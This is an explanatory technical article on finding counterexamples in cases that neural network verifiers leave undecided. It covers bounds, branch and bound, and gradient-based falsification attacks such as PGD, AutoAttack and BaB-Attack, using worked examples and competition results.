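# Searching for counterexamples where neural network verifiers give no answer

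## What does a verifier leave undecided, and why search there?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given range, not only on the inputs somebody has tested. It may end with a proof, a counterexample (a specific input on which the network goes wrong), or no answer. Verifiers often return no answer on difficult problems, which leaves engineers unsure whether the network is safe in those cases. One response is to search the unanswered cases for counterexamples, using methods that need far less computation than a proof but cannot show that the network is safe if they fail to find one.

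A network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and passes it through a simple function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 such networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Five inputs give the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Among other results, they proved that the 42 networks concerned never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. This is an example of a *property*, a condition on the outputs that should hold for every input in a stated region.

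For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. The region contains every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score throughout the region. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) puts such properties into a common form by adding a few layers to the end of the network, so that it outputs a single number y and the property becomes y > 0. Verification then means checking whether the smallest value of y over the region is positive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an *instance* as a network, a property with its region, and a timeout.

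A property is a claim about every point in a region, so refuting it is much easier than proving it. One input with y ≤ 0 refutes it, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. Passing tests cannot prove the property, because a continuous region contains infinitely many untested inputs. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

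*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often random testing misses a failure. If the property fails on a fraction ε of the region, then N independent, uniformly random tests all miss the failure with probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε of one in a million, 100,000 tests all pass about 90 percent of the time. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, for any number of tests there is a function that violates the property and still passes them all almost every time. Inferring safety from passed tests therefore requires an extra assumption, such as a known minimum size for the failing set, and generally none is available. This calculation applies to random sampling. An attack that follows the network's gradients towards low values of y is usually much better at finding failures, but it also leaves inputs untried.

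### How a bound can fail to answer

A verifier is *sound* if it returns "holds" only when the property holds for every input in the region. A sound verifier is also *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone takes fairly little computation, and verifiers usually achieve it by replacing the network with a *relaxation*, a simpler over-estimate of what the network can output. The relaxation includes every output the network can produce and some it cannot, so its smallest y is never greater than the network's smallest y, and a positive minimum in the relaxation proves the property. A minimum at or below 0 leaves the property undecided, because the network may be unable to produce the output that violates it.

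A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let

y = c − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

where c is a constant and the property is y > 0. At least one of the ReLUs is always 0 and the two together add up to the size of x, so y = c − |x|. With c = 1.5 the smallest output is 0.5 and the property holds. With c = 0.9 the smallest output is −0.1, at x = 1 and at x = −1, and the property fails.

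The crudest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in the network and ignores how the quantities depend on one another. Each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1, so it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting both outputs from c gives y ≥ c − 2. This lower bound is −0.5 for c = 1.5 and −1.1 for c = 0.9, so the verifier has to return "unknown" for both the safe network and the broken one. But y could equal c − 2 only if both ReLUs output 1 at once, and no x makes them do that. A point that violates the property in the relaxation but not in the real network is a *spurious counterexample*.

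A tighter relaxation, described by Bunel and colleagues and often known as the triangle relaxation, bounds each ReLU's output in terms of its input. For an input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the output lies between max(z, 0) and the line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example the two lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so y ≥ c − 1, which proves the property for the network with c = 1.5 at once. For c = 0.9 the bound is −0.1, which happens to be the true minimum, but the bound alone does not show that the property fails, because in the relaxation every x in the region can reach −0.1, including x = 0, where the real network outputs 0.9. To find out whether a candidate is a real counterexample, one has to run the network on it.

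The triangle relaxation does so well here only because the network is tiny. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared the bounds from several incomplete verifiers with exact values on small classifiers of handwritten digits. For perturbations limited pixel by pixel, the best bound was less than half the exact value, so a network robust to changes of 0.1 would be certified only for changes below 0.05.

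### Branch and bound, and where the time goes

Complete verifiers close this gap by splitting the problem. In the worked example, the region can be split at x = 0. On [0, 1] the second ReLU is always 0 and the first outputs x, so plain interval arithmetic now gives y ≥ c − 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on [−1, 0]. With c = 1.5, the lower bound is 0.5 on both halves, which proves the property. With c = 0.9, the lower bound is −0.1, and running the network at x = 1 gives y = −0.1, so x = 1 is a real counterexample.

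This is called *branch and bound*. In Bunel and colleagues' version, the verifier keeps a list of non-overlapping subproblems that together cover the region. For each one, it computes a lower bound on y from a relaxation and runs the network itself to look for inputs with a low y. A positive lower bound proves the property for that subproblem, so the verifier drops it. If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem again.

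An image has thousands of input dimensions, too many to split one by one, so verifiers for large networks mostly split on ReLUs instead. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), one of the methods inside the verifier that won the 2026 competition, picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and creates two subproblems, one in which that input is non-negative and one in which it is negative. In each, the ReLU is linear and adds no error. The difficulty is that N ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of signs, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10^90. Verifiers can still solve many problems because most combinations never need to be checked separately. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs settled all the others. But 10 percent of 300 ReLUs still allows 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. Katz and colleagues also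 showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance.

In practice, complete verifiers run out of time too. Katz and colleagues took 394,517 seconds, more than four days, to prove one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, and their tool timed out on the other four. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one, except that its user can get more answers by waiting longer.

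An *undecided case* is an instance, or a part of one, on which the verifier returned "unknown" or ran out of time. In the main track of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 instances, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 and found counterexamples for 1,182, according to Ladner and colleagues. That leaves 209, about 6 percent, without a correct verdict. The participants vote on which benchmarks go into this track, so the figure reflects their choice as much as the state of the tools. For a more systematic count, the proposer of one benchmark ran the same verifier on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained to make certification easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5 percent) timed out, and the rate for individual networks ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 percent.

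Researchers who use a verifier as a component often set much shorter time limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and reports timeout rates of about 1 percent on two standard image datasets and 5 percent on TaxiNet, a model for taxiing aircraft. Its robustness statistics exclude the cases that timed out. This is fair for comparing methods, but the published rate overstates robustness if violations are more common among the undecided cases than among the decided ones.

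Verifiers sometimes give no answer for reasons unrelated to how hard the question is. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave verifiers 900 seconds per instance on a benchmark of neural network code. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts were timeouts, but almost a third came within the first seconds because many tools reject a large number of the instances. A rejection gives no information about whether the property holds. The competition scores timeouts, crashes and "unknown" all as 0, so a reader of the results table cannot tell them apart.

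Whether a case is undecided depends on the tool as well as the network. Interval arithmetic cannot decide the example with c = 1.5, but the triangle relaxation can. The same happens at full scale. On one digit classifier, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues reached its 1,200-second time limit on 372 images that an earlier verifier had certified, although theirs is much stronger in most respects.

### Undecided instances and undecided subregions

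For that digit classifier, each test image is one instance. Tjeng and colleagues found a misclassified input within the allowed perturbation for 14.36 percent of the images and certified 69.19 percent, leaving 16.45 percent undecided. They could therefore state only that the classifier's error under attack lies between 14.36 and 30.81 percent, a range as wide as the share of undecided instances.

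Inside a single instance the same division applies to the inputs. When a branch-and-bound run reaches its limit, it has proved some of its subproblems, and others are still on the list. These are undecided subregions, and a verifier that reports only "timeout" throws away the information about where they lie. The worked example with c = 0.9 shows what that information is worth. The true violations are the inputs at a distance of 0.9 or more from 0, a tenth of the region. Suppose that the verifier uses interval arithmetic, does not test single inputs, and goes on cutting the outermost piece on each side in half:

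| Cuts so far | Proved (distance of x from 0) | Undecided | Share of the undecided part that violates the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 0 | nothing | 0 to 1 | 10% |
| and at ±0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 20% |
| and at ±0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 40% |
| and at ±0.875 | 0 to 0.875 | 0.875 to 1 | 80% |

A random test over the whole region finds a violation one time in ten. After three more rounds of cutting, a random test over the undecided part finds one four times in five. The rate rises because a sound proof removes only inputs on which the property holds, so every violation remains in the undecided part.

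One more cut, at ±0.9375, produces the first pieces where the property fails throughout, because even the largest possible y between 0.9375 and 1 is −0.0375. The input region now has a proved part (87.5 percent), a violated part (6.25 percent) and an undecided part (6.25 percent, between 0.875 and 0.9375). Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, so the violated part they report is a single point.

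In real networks, a subregion that comes from splitting on ReLUs is the set of inputs that give certain units certain signs. It need not be a box, and an "undecided" subregion can be empty because sometimes no input produces that combination of signs. The growing share in the table also depends on there being a counterexample to find. With c = 1.5 and no cuts, interval arithmetic leaves the whole region undecided, and a search through it could go on forever. For whole instances, being undecided could make a violation either more or less likely, because verifiers remove the easy violations along with the easy proofs, and the rest could be mostly safe or mostly unsafe. We also can't tell from the size of an undecided part how often inputs fall in it when the system is in use.

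So an engineer with a list of undecided cases needs to know in how many of them a search can find a counterexample, and how strongly a failed search in the others suggests that the property holds.

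## How does an attack turn an undecided case into a counterexample?

An attack treats an undecided case as a minimisation problem. When the property is written as y > 0, the attack minimises y. The value of y at an input is the input's *violation margin*, which shows how far it is from violating the property. For an image classifier, the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The attack looks for inputs in the region with lower and lower margins, and succeeds as soon as it finds one with y ≤ 0. It never computes a bound for the whole region, so each step takes only a little more computation than running the network.

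### Projected gradient descent

The usual choice is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a general optimisation method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made into a standard attack on image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Pick a start point x in the region, usually at random.
2. Compute the gradient of y at x, which is the slope of y in each input dimension. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes.
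3. Move every input value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers y. Only the sign of each slope matters.
4. Project the result back onto the region. If each pixel has its own limits, this just means clipping any value that has gone past its limit.
5. Run the network. If y ≤ 0, stop and report x. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a set number of rounds start again from a new random point.

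One round replaces x with Π(x − α · sign(∇y(x))), where Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues use the same loop but maximise the training loss instead of minimising the margin.

The signed step suits regions that limit each pixel separately. If the slopes at x are g₁, …, gₙ, moving every value by α against its slope lowers y by roughly α(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If y is close to linear, no other change of at most α per value lowers it more. Small slopes add up, so for a colour image with 3,072 values and a slope of 0.01 in each, a step of 0.01 lowers y by about 0.3.

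In the worked example with c = 0.9, which interval arithmetic left undecided, y = 0.9 − |x| on [−1, 1]. Starting at x = 0.2 with a step of 0.3, PGD needs three rounds:

| Round | Slope of y | x after the move | x after projection | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

With c = 1.5, the same three rounds also end at x = 1, but y = 0.5 there, and no number of restarts will find a violation.

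MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* documents a MATLAB interface to the verifier α,β-CROWN, with typical settings for the attack. By default, the attack takes 100 steps from each of 64 random starts, with a step size of one eighth of the region's width, and stops at the first counterexample. In an example with 20 images of handwritten digits, 100 restarts and no branch and bound, the tool proves robustness for 4 images, finds counterexamples for 13 and leaves 3 undecided. Without the attack, those 13 would have been undecided too.

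### Why one attack is not enough

PGD only moves downhill, so its end point depends on its starting point. Suppose the second ReLU in the worked example has half the weight, so that y = 0.9 − ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x). The property still fails near x = 1, where y = −0.1, but at x = −1 the margin is 0.4. From any start to the left of 0, PGD moves to −1 and stays there. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and 64 random starts are practically certain to include one to the right of 0. A start at exactly x = 0, the centre of the region, always fails, because most software sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0. The computed slope of y there is then 0, and PGD never moves.

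The formula for random testing also applies to restarts if the share of failing inputs is replaced by p, the share of start points that lead to a violation. In the example, 50 percent of start points lead to a violation, while 5 percent of inputs fail, which shows how much the gradient helps. But nobody knows p for a real network, and if it is 1 percent, a run of 64 restarts still finds no violation about half the time.

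Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They concluded that other methods that use only gradients were unlikely to find much better points, though isolated ones might exist. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that restarts matter most against networks trained for robustness.

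The step size can also make an attack miss a counterexample. Suppose the property is violated when y = |x − 0.5| − 0.1 is negative, which happens only for x between 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from x = 0.35 with a step of 0.3, PGD alternates forever between 0.35 and 0.65, where y = 0.05. With half the step, it moves from 0.35 to 0.5 and finds the violation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps brought an improvement, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far. With the usual training loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 image classifiers.

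The choice of loss made a bigger difference in the same experiments. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. When p is very close to 1, the loss is almost flat. If the correct label's score is 110 higher than all the others, every other label has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as 0. All slopes are then exactly 0 and PGD cannot move. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can therefore defeat the attack without changing any of the network's decisions or making it more robust. Croce and Hein found a published defence where almost every slope was 0. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work again.

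Using the margin as the loss mostly avoids this problem. Across the 43 classifiers, the best fixed-step attack found no counterexample on 54.84 percent of the images with cross-entropy and on 50.42 percent with the margin. Switching to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the figure only to 54.00 percent. Extreme scaling can still interfere with the margin, so Croce and Hein also tried dividing it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels any constant factor. On individual networks, the plain margin did up to 21 percent worse than this ratio and never more than 5 percent better. Running several losses protects against one of them failing badly.

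Changing the loss doesn't help a gradient-based attack when the network's own gradient is zero. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes traffic-sign classifiers with layers that output only the sign of their input. A sign function has slope 0 everywhere except at its jump, so an ordinary backward pass returns only zeros. Gradient-free search avoids this problem by comparing the network's outputs at different inputs. Square Attack, for example, changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that improve the loss.

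Croce and Hein combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that claimed robustness. In all but two cases it found more violations than the original papers had reported, and for 13 networks it cut robust accuracy by more than 10 percent. The original papers had run attacks too, so a failed attack is little evidence of robustness unless one knows which attack was run and with what settings.

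### Properties that are not about labels

Attack libraries expect a classifier and a correct label, but many properties concern numerical outputs. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer show how to rewrite these properties so that existing attacks can handle them. One of their examples is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone using greyscale camera images of 200 by 200 pixels. It outputs a steering angle S and a collision probability P. The property requires S to stay between −5° and 5° whenever P ≤ 0.1.

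Their tool, DNNF, rewrites this in four steps:

1. It negates the property. A violation is an image with P ≤ 0.1 and either S < −5° or S > 5°.
2. It splits the negation at the "or" into two separate problems, one for each direction of steering.
3. It adds a layer to the end of the network that measures how far an image is from meeting each condition. For S < −5°, the layer computes ReLU(P − 0.1) and ReLU(S + 5). Each is 0 if its condition holds and positive otherwise. (To deal with the strict inequality, DNNF replaces −5 by the next lower number that the computer can represent.)
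4. It adds an output layer with two scores, the sum s of these terms and a constant 0. The label "no violation" wins as long as s > 0.

The result is a classifier whose correct label is always "no violation", and any input that gets a different label violates the original property. For an image with P = 0.3 and S = −2°, s = 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. If an attack changes the image until P = 0.05 and S = −6°, both terms are 0 and the attack has found a counterexample, so s is the violation margin. DNNF also puts a layer in front of the network that maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the limits of each input, so every attack can search the same box.

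Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the rewritten ones hold, so a counterexample to any rewritten property is also a counterexample to the original. The conditions must be linear inequalities, but they can involve the network's inputs as well as its outputs, because DNNF also passes the inputs to the added layers. The method can compare two networks by joining them into one. It fully covers 16 of 17 benchmarks from the literature and their own work. The exception is a cruise-control property about behaviour over time.

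The attack depends on how the user writes the conditions, because s adds a probability to an angle. If the angle is in degrees, the steering term usually dominates and the attack mostly works on that term. Ecosyste.ms' *dnnf* reproduces a sample run from the tool's instructions in which the DroNet property uses radians and replaces the probability with the network's raw collision score. The threshold for that score is −2.197, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1. PGD found a violation in that run in 0.69 seconds.

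*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists DNNF as an entrant that only looks for counterexamples. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) used DNNF to run PGD and other attacks on networks trained on data from physical systems.

The reduction let Shriver and colleagues compare five attacks and a random-mutation tool, TensorFuzz, with several verifiers on the same problems. On 100 problems for two versions of DAVE, a network that steers a car, the verifiers found 33 violations with a limit of one hour per problem. The attacks found 82, including all of those 33. No method was always best. TensorFuzz found more violations than any of the attacks on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 5 inputs, but none on DAVE, which has 30,000. The attack DeepFool found 44 violations on the smaller DAVE network and none on the larger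 one, perhaps because its default settings did not suit the larger network. Shriver and colleagues recommend running many attacks in parallel, alongside a verifier.

Splitting at every "or" becomes expensive when a property has many parts. Robustness for a classifier with 200 labels can fail in 199 ways, one for each wrong label, so DNNF would create 199 problems. Shriver's newer tool Agate, which entered the 2026 competition, puts all of them into a single model. One way to do this is to take the smallest of the sums. For DroNet, that would be

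min( ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5), ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S) ),

which is 0 exactly when the image violates the property in one direction or the other. A single attack can then look for every kind of violation at once. The disadvantage of a minimum is that its gradient follows only the violation that currently seems nearest, and that one may be a dead end. Attacking each part separately takes longer but tries every kind of violation from every start. AutoAttack compromises by aiming some of its attacks at nine wrong labels in turn.

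### Before, during or after the proof attempt

A verifier and an attack can run in either order or at the same time. The tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition include several arrangements.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool from RWTH Aachen University, first runs PGD to look for a counterexample. If PGD finds nothing, SuperSimple tries to prove the property with CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If this bound is too loose, it tries α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bound. If that also fails, it returns "unknown" without splitting the problem. On the worked example with c = 0.9, PGD finds the counterexample x = 1, so SuperSimple computes no bounds. With c = 1.5, PGD finds nothing and CROWN then proves the property, because its upper lines are the ones from the triangle relaxation.

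NNV, from Vanderbilt University, also searches first, but it simulates the network on a fixed number of inputs instead of running PGD. If none of them violates the property, it computes the set of outputs the network can reach, starting with a loose over-estimate and moving to a tighter one if needed. Where possible, it finishes with an exact calculation, which can describe the complete set of counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same order for the year before. Simulation takes little compute and works on any network that runs, but it covers little of a region with thousands of input dimensions, so NNV probably leaves more easy violations to its slow later stages than a tool with PGD. The same university's newer tool, n2v, includes PGD.

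SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, first tests points from a Sobol sequence, which spreads samples evenly over the region. It then improves the points with the most extreme outputs, using particle swarm optimisation, a global method in which many candidates move together, and a local optimiser. Finally, it searches around the best points for violations. It has no stage that can soundly prove a property holds. Das (2025) had already described a related tool, BoxRL-NNV, which treats the network as a black box and needs no graphics processor.

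If SobolBox finds no counterexample, it may still report that the property holds, based on the range of outputs its search reached. This range is an under-estimate, whereas a relaxation gives an over-estimate, so the result is not a proof. In the example with unequal ReLU weights, a search stuck on the left would have reached only margins from 0.4 to 0.9, and the tool would have wrongly reported that the property holds. The tool's description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", and an engineer should count such cases as undecided.

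Agate runs a simple attack and a branch-and-bound verifier with interval arithmetic in parallel on the same instance, both on the graphics processor unless the network is very small. The user therefore does not have to decide how long to attack before attempting a proof. But the attack and the verifier slow each other down because they share one processor, and the verifier's interval bounds are crude. A late bug also made Agate's counterexamples invalid in the competition, which hurt its results.

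α,β-CROWN lets its user choose. The MathWorks page lists "before" as the default position of the attack and offers "middle", "after", "skip" and a setting for attacks while the verifier splits the input region. For the ACAS Xu networks, the tool's configuration in MathWorks' documentation uses "after" and waits 80 seconds before it attacks during splitting. The small size of these networks probably explains this. Shriver and colleagues found that on ACAS Xu the verifier Neurify often found violations faster than the attacks did, whereas on DAVE the attacks were about ten times faster.

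The best order depends mainly on how long a failed proof takes. Suppose that out of 100 instances a verifier can prove 60, an attack can find violations in 30, and neither can settle the last 10. Each attack takes 5 seconds. A slow verifier takes 20 seconds for a successful proof and 300 seconds to time out, while a quick bound takes 1 second either way. The total times are then:

| Order | With the slow verifier | With the quick bound |
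|---|---|---|
| Attack first | 4,700 s | 570 s |
| In parallel, on separate machines | 4,350 s | 260 s |
| Attack only after "unknown" | 13,400 s | 300 s |

Running the attack before the slow verifier avoids 30 timeouts, but running it before the quick bound wastes time on 60 instances that the bound could have proved in a second each. A sensible pipeline therefore computes a quick bound, attacks the instances it leaves undecided, and then runs branch and bound on the rest.

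In this calculation, the same 10 instances remain undecided whatever order the stages run in. The order matters if all stages share one time limit, as they do in the competition. A 5-second attack barely shortens a 300-second proof attempt, but a proof attempt that uses the whole limit leaves no time for the attack. Instances with violations that PGD would have found in seconds then time out.

The order in which the verifier and the attack run also affects which instances count as undecided. If the verifier runs first, it passes 40 undecided instances to the attack, which finds violations in 30 of them, a success rate of 75 percent. If the attack runs first on the same networks and properties, only 10 instances remain undecided, and running the same attack on them again will probably find nothing. A reported success rate on undecided cases therefore means little unless the reader knows which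 attacks the verifier had already run. A search run after a modern verifier has to do something the built-in attack did not, such as using another loss, searching for longer, or starting from the places where the proof failed.

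## How can a failed proof show the search where to look?

A branch-and-bound run has often computed bounds for hundreds or thousands of subproblems by the time it reaches its limit. Three of its by-products can help a search for counterexamples. The first is the lower bound on y for each open subproblem, which is negative, since the verifier would otherwise have closed that subproblem. The second is the input at which the relaxation reaches that bound. The third is the list of subproblems the verifier has already proved, which the search can skip.

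The input that minimizes the verifier's lower bound takes almost no extra work to find. Verifiers of the CROWN family bound y from below by a linear function of the inputs, y ≥ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Over a box, this function is lowest at the corner where each input takes its lower limit if its weight is positive and its upper limit if its weight is negative. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses this corner as its candidate counterexample. Li, Song and Li also considered linear programming and PGD. A linear programming solver would find the exact minimum of the relaxation, but such solvers mostly run on the CPU, while the verifier bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. PGD is fast, but when it fails it returns a point where nothing is violated, which gives no clue to why the proof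 failed.

The simplest use of the corner is to run the network on it, which is how the verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) looks for counterexamples. If the corner is a spurious counterexample, it can still serve as a starting point for PGD or show which part of the relaxation is too loose.

### When the lowest bound points the wrong way

It seems natural to search first where the bound is lowest. A network with one input and four ReLUs shows when this works and when it doesn't. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let

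y = 0.5 − 1.2·ReLU(−x) + 1.2·ReLU(−2x − 1) + w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(2x − 1),

where w is a positive constant and the property is again y > 0. For negative x, y falls from 0.5 at x = 0 to −0.1 at x = −0.5 and climbs back to 0.5 at x = −1. The property therefore fails around −0.5. For positive x, the last two terms never add up to less than 0, so y stays at 0.5 or above whatever the value of w.

Suppose the verifier uses a ReLU's exact output when the sign of its input is fixed, and otherwise allows any output between 0 and the largest possible value. After a split at x = 0, each half still has one ReLU whose input can take either sign. On the left, the bound is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which the relaxation reaches at x = −1. On the right, it is 0.5 − w, reached at x = 0. The network outputs 0.5 at both points, so both counterexamples are spurious and the verifier has to choose which half to split next.

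| w | Bound on the left | Bound on the right | True minimum on the left | True minimum on the right | Half with the lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | left (violated) |
| 3 | −0.7 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | right (safe) |

With w = 1, the verifier splits the left half at −0.5 and gets a bound of −0.1 for the piece between −0.5 and 0. It then runs the network at x = −0.5 and finds a real counterexample. With w = 3, it splits the right half first and proves both pieces before it turns to the left, which takes two extra bounds. In a large network, the verifier may need thousands of subproblems to close the loose branch, and it may run out of time first.

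A bound equals the true minimum minus the error of the relaxation. The error is 0.6 on the left and w on the right. Ranking subproblems by their bounds therefore works as long as the errors are similar, but goes wrong when one relaxation is much looser than the rest.

The spurious counterexample on the left, x = −1, is useful in both cases. Starting there with a step of 0.25, PGD moves to −0.75, where y = 0.2, and then to −0.5, where it finds the violation. Starting from the spurious counterexample on the right, x = 0, PGD doesn't move because the computed slope there is 0.

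### Early combinations of search and proof

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes Charon, an early tool that combined the search for counterexamples with the search for proofs. Charon first runs a gradient search on the region. If this finds no violation, it attempts a proof with an over-estimate of the network's outputs, and if the proof fails, it splits the region and repeats both steps on each part. A policy learned beforehand on training problems chooses how precise an over-estimate to use and where to split, based partly on the point that the gradient search reached. The failed attack therefore guides the proof, but the failed proof helps the attack only indirectly, by giving it smaller regions to search.

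Charon splits the input region itself. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that this is intractable for images.

Guo, Wan and colleagues proposed *eager falsification* in 2021. Their method treats each wrong label as a separate subproblem, measures the "affinity" between labels and starts with the wrong labels that most resemble the correct one. For a handwritten 4, it would presumably try 9 before 0. If one of the first subproblems yields a counterexample, the verifier can skip the rest. The later tools apply this idea to the subproblems inside a branch-and-bound tree, which may contain many thousands of them.

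### Using the bounds to attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, adapted the verifier's branch-and-bound method into an attack called BaB-Attack. They observe that verifiers typically split the subproblem with the worst bound first. This suits a proof, which needs every bound to become positive. A split usually raises the bound, so a different subproblem soon has the worst one, and the search tree grows wide rather than deep. But counterexamples show up reliably only deep in the tree, where most ReLUs have a fixed sign and the relaxation is nearly exact.

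BaB-Attack therefore goes down quickly and accepts that it may miss something on the way. Its main search works as follows:

1. Split on D ReLUs at once, which gives 2^D subproblems, and bound all of them in one batch on the graphics processor.
2. Discard every subproblem with a positive bound.
3. Draw K of the others at random, giving a subproblem with bound L a weight of exp(−0.1·L).
4. Split each of these K on another D ReLUs and repeat.
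5. Meanwhile, pass the most promising subproblems to a mixed integer programming (MIP) solver, a general-purpose optimiser that represents each ReLU's sign as a variable equal to 0 or 1. Many signs are already fixed, so the solver has a much smaller problem than the original one.

The weights favour low bounds only mildly, so a branch whose bound is low just because its relaxation is loose does not dominate the search. A subproblem with a bound of −5 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a bound of −1.

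A second search runs at the same time on the main processor and starts from the bottom of the tree. It uses a pool of inputs that come close to violating the property, found by PGD and other attacks that need little compute. Every ReLU has a definite sign on each of these inputs. The second search frees some of the signs, keeps the others fixed and has the MIP solver look for a violation nearby. The search from the top can also use the pool to skip several levels, by fixing the signs that many of these inputs share.

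Zhang, Wang and colleagues aimed this attack at instances that no verifier could prove and on which both AutoAttack and 1,000 steps of PGD from 500 starts had failed, according to Huan Zhang's conference slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. BaB-Attack still found counterexamples among them, and it was about ten times faster than giving the whole problem to a MIP solver. This is good evidence that bounds from a failed proof can lead to violations that a strong search of the input space misses, because instances that such a search could solve had been excluded. BaB-Attack needs much more computation than PGD, so it makes sense only after PGD has failed. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

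Like other attacks, BaB-Attack normally proves nothing when it fails, because it never returns to the subproblems it did not draw. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that it could become complete by returning to them, but with so many ReLUs this would often take too much time and memory.

### Ordering the whole proof

A verifier can also put suspicious subproblems first without giving up on the others. If it finds a counterexample early, it saves the remaining work, and if there is none, it eventually closes every subproblem and has a proof. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced a score for this purpose, and Zhang, Bandara and colleagues use the same score in their verifier Oliva. For an open subproblem with a spurious counterexample, it is

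λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where depth is the number of ReLUs already split, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subproblem's bound and p_min is the lowest bound. The constant λ, normally 0.5, sets the balance between the two terms. Proved subproblems score −∞, and a real counterexample scores +∞ and ends the run.

The depth term is meant to correct for loose relaxations. The relaxation has less error after more splits, so a bound that is still negative is better evidence of a violation. But on a network with 6,244 ReLUs, a subproblem 40 splits deep gets only 0.003 from the depth term, while the bound term can contribute up to 0.5. The score therefore ranks subproblems almost entirely by their bounds and would rank the wrong half higher in the example with w = 3.

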